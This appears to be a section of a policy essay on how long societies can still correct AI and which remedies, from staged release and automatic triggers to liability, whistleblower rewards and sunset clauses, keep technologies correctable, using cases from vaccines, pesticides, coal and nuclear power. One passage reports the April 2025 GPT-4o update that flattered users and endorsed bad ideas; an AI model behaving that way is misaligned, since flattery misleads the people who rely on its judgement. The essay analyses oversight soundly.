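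Most warnings about a closing window give no date. CFG describes the window as "rapidly narrowing" without estimating when it will close. Forecasters who give dates usually predict when AI will reach a technical milestone and assume that correction will be much harder afterwards. The table includes *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025.

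| Forecast | Milestone | Main assumption | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | AI completes month-long tasks by about 2030 | The horizon doubles every seven months or so | Probably too late; the current pace would reach this in autumn 2027 |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | AI automates AI research in 2027 | AI speeds up its own development | Disputed |
| AI Futures model, as METR described it in January 2026 | AI automates coding between 2028 and 2050 | The date depends on how much easier each doubling becomes | Too early to judge |
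| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | AI may fully take over its own improvement in under a year | The doubled pace continues without bottlenecks | Too early to judge |

*AI 2027* shows how hard it is to judge the accuracy of such forecasts. Mowshowitz estimates that real progress is several months ahead of the scenario, because METR found that AI was already doubling the pace of research at Anthropic. Naam finds that the scenario implied task horizons more than 100 times as long as those OpenAI and Google measured on real work. Both could be right, since a model can greatly speed up research by doing thousands of short tasks.

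Campaigners have set political deadlines too. In March 2023 an open letter called for an immediate six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but no leading developer paused. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people called for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, governments have not reached one.

Neither failure shows that the window has closed. The EU finished its AI Act and California passed SB 53 after the pause letter's six months had run out. People who set deadlines also have reasons to choose early ones. An early date attracts attention to a campaign, and a company raising money benefits if investors expect powerful AI soon. But past deadlines that passed harmlessly aren't good evidence that the next one will, because even a window that eventually closed for good would have stayed open through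 every earlier deadline.

A larger weakness is that none of the forecasts in the table estimates resistance to correction or the capacity to act. The window closes when resistance exceeds that capacity. A developer could automate its research in 2027 and still obey a court in 2030. A country could also lose the ability to correct AI before any developer automates its research, for example by passing a weak national law that overrides stronger state laws.

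### Observations that would favour each side

| Evidence | Would favour a short window | Would favour a long window |
|---|---|---|
| Real tasks inside AI companies | Internal horizons catch up with METR's trend | The gap keeps growing |
| Open-ended research | Expert reviewers accept papers that AI agents write alone | They keep rejecting them |
| Computing power | Research accelerates even when a company adds few chips | It slows until new data centres open |
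| Dependence on staff | A developer loses many researchers and barely slows down | Departures still delay its models |
| The EU's investigations | Lawsuits or missing evidence stall them while new models appear | Developers change how they test agents within months |

The EU's investigations are the most direct test of whether the window is still open, because they can show whether a regulator is able to correct the technology and the companies behind it. The other observations concern only the technology or the companies. Even a quick success would show only that the Commission can change how companies test their agents, and making them withdraw a profitable model would be much harder.

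MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that each advance may look too small to justify alarm. They suggest agreeing beforehand on a trigger point, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Someone would have to measure that share inside the companies and be free to publish it. METR's October assessment suggests that even an evaluator with unusually good access may not be free to publish what it finds.

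## Keeping a technology correctable

Nobody knows how long the window for correcting AI will stay open, so a government may do better to keep later correction possible than to guess the right moment to act. In the worked example on the timing of action, raising the chance that a later correction would be possible from 50 to 90 per cent was worth about half the cost of acting immediately. Governments and companies have tried several ways to keep technologies correctable, from vaccines to coal, with mixed results.

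### Collingridge's remedies

According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge advised societies to keep several technical options available rather than rely on one, and to prefer many small units to a few large ones. When nobody can tell in advance how much a mistake would cost to fix, he favoured options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them wastes less money. Genus and Stirling take this to mean that governments should avoid giving generous subsidies and tax breaks to the technologies they prefer.

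Building in small units sacrifices economies of scale, which Collingridge accepted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country needs new power stations only if demand grows. One large station costs 100 and earns 130 if demand grows, but nothing otherwise. Ten small stations would earn the same 130 in total but cost 12 each, and planners would learn after building two whether they need the rest. If demand grows, the large station makes a profit of 30 and the small ones make 10. If it doesn't, the large station loses 100 and the small ones lose 24. The large station has the higher expected profit only if the chance that demand will grow is more than about 79 per cent.

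Construction records give this advice some support. Flyvbjerg and Gardner report in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023) that nuclear power projects cost on average 120 per cent more than planned, compared with 13 per cent for wind and 1 per cent for solar. These figures show that projects built from small, repeated units stay closer to budget, but not that their owners give them up more willingly. For AI, the same advice would mean smaller models and more suppliers, and users could lose a lot if the largest models remain the most useful.

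Collingridge also wanted people to keep monitoring a technology after adopting it. The United States did this with RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. Regulators licensed it in August 1998. By the following July, a national reporting system had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction, and officials advised doctors to stop using the vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew it in October. The vaccine had been on sale for about a year and its maker had many other products, so few people had much to lose from its withdrawal. But no replacement reached the American market until 2006. Rotavirus was killing hundreds of thousands of children a year in poor countries, where the vaccine would probably have saved far more children than it harmed.

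Collingridge's remedies are less useful where power is unequal. He thought that learning by trial and error required groups with different interests to share power, each with a veto. A veto would stop one group from rushing the others into a mistake, but the owners of an entrenched technology could also use theirs to block a correction. He also did not explain how weaker groups could win a veto. His remedies therefore work best early, before anyone has much to lose.

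### Rules that change with the evidence

In the last part of *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson accepts that some decisions can't wait for good evidence. He wants officials to explore how people might use a new capability without demanding the proof scientists require for a new finding. He would also let regulators restrict some uses, and even some research, in advance. His example is the gene-editing kit, which sold for about $200 when he was writing. Once thousands of hobbyists own such kits, nobody can supervise them all, so a government that wants to control their use has to act earlier.

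Rules made this early will often be wrong. Parson therefore wants regulators to be able to tighten, loosen or redirect them, and would delegate more decisions to technically competent bodies, including some about which technologies a rule covers. He concedes that this would move power from elected politicians to experts, and that companies would need some way to challenge the experts' decisions. He offers the proposal as a middle course between outright bans and regulation that looks increasingly ineffectual.

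Agencies have a poor record of revising their rules. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) examined 32 American schemes for reconsidering old rules, most of them about health, safety or the environment. Only five both gathered new evidence and used it to revise the rules. In six cases, agencies had promised regular reviews, but the researchers could not confirm that any had taken place. The highway safety agency studied the effects of its rules, but its staff knew of no rule it had adjusted as a result.

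Air pollution regulation was the most developed of the five successes. Congress required the EPA to review its health standards every five years. As studies showed that smaller particles did more harm, the agency moved its limits from visible smoke to particles under 10 micrometres across, and then to those under 2.5. It often missed the five-year deadline, and began several reviews only after it was sued. Even so, the figures that McCray and colleagues cite imply that controls on particles produced roughly two-thirds of the estimated benefits of all US federal regulation.

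Congress also gave the EPA more money for research on particles than the agency had requested, and the National Academy of Sciences advised on how to spend it. Such funding keeps correction possible only if the funders can't steer the results, as Ethyl could with Kehoe's laboratory. One way to prevent this is joint funding, which the Health Effects Institute has received from the EPA and the motor industry since 1980. When industry groups attacked the Harvard study behind the 1997 limit on fine particles, the institute commissioned outside researchers to reanalyse the data, and in 2000 they confirmed the study's main findings. Because carmakers paid half the institute's costs, critics could not easily dismiss it as the regulator's ally.

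### Staged release and withdrawal

A staged release lets a developer find some of the harm while a technology still has few users. It makes correction easier only if the developer can also withdraw the product. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four stages between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest version, and reported no strong evidence of misuse during that period. Because it published the weights at each stage, it could have withheld the next version but could not have recalled those already released. Two graduate students also published their own copy of the full model in August, three months before OpenAI released the original.

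Withdrawal worked better in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it, and had overruled some expert testers who thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. The trial had failed to catch the problem, but OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days after the release. It could do so because it ran the model on its own servers and still had the old version.

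Once people depend on a product, its developer can find it hard to withdraw, even with full technical control. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5. Many users who had grown attached to the old model protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. If a model turned out to be dangerous, its developer would face the same protests, along with complaints from businesses whose software relied on it. A developer could test its ability to withdraw a model by briefly switching it off while few people use it and seeing what breaks.

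### Rules that tighten automatically

With an automatic trigger, legislators agree in advance on what will happen if a measurement passes some threshold, so an industry can't stop the response simply by blocking a new law. Switzerland used one for its levy on carbon dioxide from heating fuels. The rules required the levy to start in 2008 unless emissions in 2006 were at least 6 per cent below their 1990 level. They were only 4.6 per cent below, according to the Swiss government's *CO2 levy on heating fuels to be introduced as of January 2008*, so the levy began.

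Later rules worked the same way. The Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Imposition of the CO2 levy on thermal fuels* records that emissions missed their interim targets in the checks of 2013, 2015, 2017 and 2021, and that the levy rose the following January each time. Swissinfo reported that in the 2021 check, emissions were 31 per cent below the 1990 level instead of the required 33 per cent, so the levy rose from 96 to 120 Swiss francs per tonne. The authorities adjusted the figures for the weather, so a mild winter could not prevent an increase.

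The Swiss trigger worked as intended, but four missed targets in a row suggest that each increase was too small. It also worked only within limits that politicians had set. The levy never applied to petrol or diesel. In June 2021 voters narrowly rejected a law that would have allowed the levy to rise to 210 francs, and current legislation provides for no further increases, according to the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *CO2 statistics* page.

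A trigger also needs a measurement that the industry doesn't control. Switzerland calculates its emissions from national energy statistics, whereas the trigger MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest for AI would depend on the companies' internal figures.

### Permissions that expire

A sunset clause makes a law or a permission lapse on a set date unless somebody renews it. A sunset clause on a restriction helps the restriction's opponents, who need only prevent a vote on renewal. This happened with the American ban on assault weapons, which Congress passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit and let expire in 2004. A sunset clause on a permission instead requires the producer to show that the product still deserves it.

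The European Union approves a pesticide's active substance for 10 to 15 years, after which the manufacturer must apply for renewal and undergo a new risk assessment, according to Ecotox Blog's *European Commission proposes indefinite approval of pesticide active substances*. An earlier review of about 1,000 older substances shows how much the burden of proof matters. EUbusiness reports that 26 per cent passed and about 70 substances failed. The other 67 per cent were eliminated because manufacturers submitted no application, submitted an incomplete one or withdrew it. Some of those substances may have been safe but not worth the cost of testing.

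*Industry Myths*, a briefing from PAN Europe, a group that campaigns against pesticides, counts 54 substances that lost their approval through the renewal process after 2011. The total number of approved substances fell only from 427 to 421, so regular expiry did not leave farmers without products. But if a review runs late, the Commission must extend the approval, as the European Ombudsman explains, so delay benefits the manufacturer.

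The pesticide industry could soon be free of many of these deadlines. In December 2025 the Commission proposed unlimited approval for all but the most hazardous substances, with reassessment only when there was a specific reason for concern. It argued that regulators could concentrate on the real risks and that administrative costs would fall by 25 to 35 per cent. PAN Europe's *New report* (2026) draws on an investigation by another campaign group to argue that the pesticide industry shaped the plan. Both could be true, since a rule can be expensive to run and unwelcome to the companies it covers.

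EU governments rejected unlimited approval for most pesticide substances in September 2026. According to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *EU-Staaten gegen unbefristete Zulassung von Pestiziden*, they instead want to extend first approvals to 15 years and renewals to as many as 25. Sandin (2026) reported in *Bekämpningsmedel på obestämd tid* that the European Parliament struggled to agree on a compromise and postponed a decisive vote in November. An expiry date gives regulators a regular chance to correct a product, but industry can lobby against the date itself.

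### Liability and insurance

Compulsory insurance can strengthen liability by giving insurers a financial reason to inspect the companies they cover. American nuclear power shows both the strengths and the limits of compulsory insurance. In the 1950s private insurers would cover a plant for only $60 million, much less than a serious accident could cost. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped liability at that amount plus $500 million from the government. Congress later required the owners of all the other reactors to contribute if an accident costs more than one plant's insurance covers, and about $16 billion is now available in total.

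Every owner therefore loses money if another is careless. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up an institute that inspects its members' plants, and insurers have used its ratings in setting premiums. Fear of stricter regulation probably motivated the industry at least as much as the shared liability did. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for the accident, far below the cap, so the system has yet to be tested by a catastrophe. Victims or taxpayers would bear any costs above the cap, which weakens the owners' incentive to prevent the worst accidents.

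AI developers could share liability in the same way, but insurers would find it hard to set premiums because they have no record of large AI accidents from which to estimate losses.

### Legal protection for whistleblowers

Whistleblowers can make correction possible sooner by revealing what a company knows. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned retaliation against employees of listed companies who reported fraud. But the law professor Richard Moberly found that in the act's first three years, employees won only 3.6 per cent of the cases that government investigators decided, and often lost because officials read the law narrowly.

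Rewards seem to work better than protection alone. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the health care frauds in the sample, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. In health care, a whistleblower can often claim a share of what the government recovers. The industry may differ in other ways, but a large reward at least replaces some of the income a whistleblower stands to lose. Kokotajlo's stake in OpenAI made up most of his family's wealth, and a ban on retaliation would not have replaced it.

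Many whistleblower laws protect only people who report something illegal, and building a dangerous model may break no law. California's SB 53 also covers reports of a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. But its new protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer on another team who noticed the same danger would have to rely on older, more general laws.

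### Limits on profit and payments to the losers

If wealth makes controllers resist correction, limiting what they can earn should weaken their resistance. OpenAI's profit caps did not last long enough to test this, because the company removed them once it needed more money from investors. The United States went much further with nuclear energy. A 1946 law gave the government's Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissile material and the plants that produced it, so no private investor could profit from a reactor.

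Government ownership of nuclear technology did not prevent a vested interest from forming. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both developing the technology and keeping people safe from it, and during the bomb tests of the 1950s it assured people living downwind that the fallout was harmless. Congress let private companies own reactors in 1954 but left the commission to both promote and regulate the industry, and did not separate the two jobs until 1974. Removing private profit may therefore do little to keep a technology correctable if the new owner's budget and reputation depend on it.

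A government that compensates owners lets them keep their gains and pays them to accept a correction. Germany's 2020 coal law requires the country to stop burning coal for power by 2038. Under the law, owners of hard coal plants bid in auctions for payments to close, and the government accepted those who asked for the least money per unit of capacity and emissions saved. In the first auction, it bought out 11 plants for €317 million, including one at Moorburg in Hamburg that had been in full operation for only about six years. Owners of plants burning lignite, a dirtier form of coal, negotiated directly with the government and obtained up to €4.35 billion.

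Critics objected that many lignite plants would soon have lost money anyway. The auctions forced owners to compete, whereas the negotiations let two large companies bargain with a government that wanted a quick agreement. Compensation can also encourage investors to build what a government may later pay them to close. A government could reduce this risk by announcing in advance that it will not compensate anyone who invests after a certain date.

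### Why voluntary promises fail

A company can adopt some of these measures without a law, but it may lose business if its rivals don't do the same. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models this as a race to build a new AI system. In a simplified version with invented numbers, two firms compete for a prize of 100. Safety precautions cost 10 and slow a firm down, so a firm that skips them always beats one that doesn't. But a winner that skipped them has a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that wipes out the prize. If both firms make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. The table shows what a firm can expect to earn.

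| | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Firm takes precautions | 40 | −10 |
| Firm skips them | 70 | 35 |

Each firm earns more by skipping precautions, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip them and earn 35 each, although they would earn 40 each if both were careful. The public also bears the damage from any disaster. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause.

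If a regulator catches careless firms half the time and removes them from the race, a firm that skips precautions earns 35 against a careful rival and about 26 against a careless one. A firm that takes precautions earns 40 against either. With these numbers, taking precautions is the better choice when the regulator catches more than 43 per cent of careless firms. As Bova and colleagues acknowledge, the same regulator would also slow firms down when the risk is too small to justify the delay.

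How a government pays its inspectors also affects how well they inspect. Bova and colleagues consider private regulators, licensed by the government, who must spend money to get good at detecting violations. If the government pays them only for the violations they catch, good regulators earn little, because companies behave well when they know inspections will be thorough. The regulators then stop investing, and companies become careless again. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators regularly unless they miss a violation they should have found. The government would need enough expertise of its own to discover the violations they missed.

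Promises also fail for reasons other than competition. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies, including the main American rivals, made the same eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 specific actions and looked for public evidence of each up to the end of 2024. Scores ranged from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI, with an average of 53 per cent. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

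Those scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, security teams have good reasons for secrecy, and some of the companies do little model development. But the White House had set no penalties and had no way to check compliance, so neither it nor the public could distinguish a company that complied without saying so from one that did nothing. Wang and colleagues recommend more specific commitments, tailored to what each company does, with evidence that outsiders can verify.

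Besides verification, enforcement would need penalties that outweigh the value of winning the race. For AI, that value may exceed any fine a regulator now imposes, so the power to delay a release is likely to matter more than fines. The rules must also reach foreign rivals. The Montreal Protocol did this by restricting trade with countries that stayed out, and governments that control the supply of advanced chips could try similar restrictions.

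### Capture and abuse of corrective powers

A power to correct a technology is also a power over whoever uses it. England's Licensing of the Press Act of 1662 required official approval before anyone printed a book, and limited the number of master printers. The government used the Act to suppress criticism. The Stationers' Company, the guild of printers and booksellers, helped enforce it and so protected its own monopoly, a clear case of regulatory capture. The Act was temporary, and in 1695 the House of Commons declined to renew it.

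A government that could halt an AI model might threaten to do so if the company's chatbot criticised ministers, or if the company refused to work for the army or police. Large developers could also press for safety tests that only they could afford. Narrow legal grounds, published reasons and a right of appeal make abuse harder, but they also slow justified corrections. Under Anthropic's draft bill, for example, the need to persuade a judge would slow them.

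American aviation law lets a regulator act quickly while keeping its decisions open to independent review. In an emergency, the Federal Aviation Administration can immediately suspend an airline's operating certificate. The airline can appeal to a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, which must decide within 60 days. Under similar rules, an AI regulator could stop a release at once but would have to defend the decision before independent judges within weeks.
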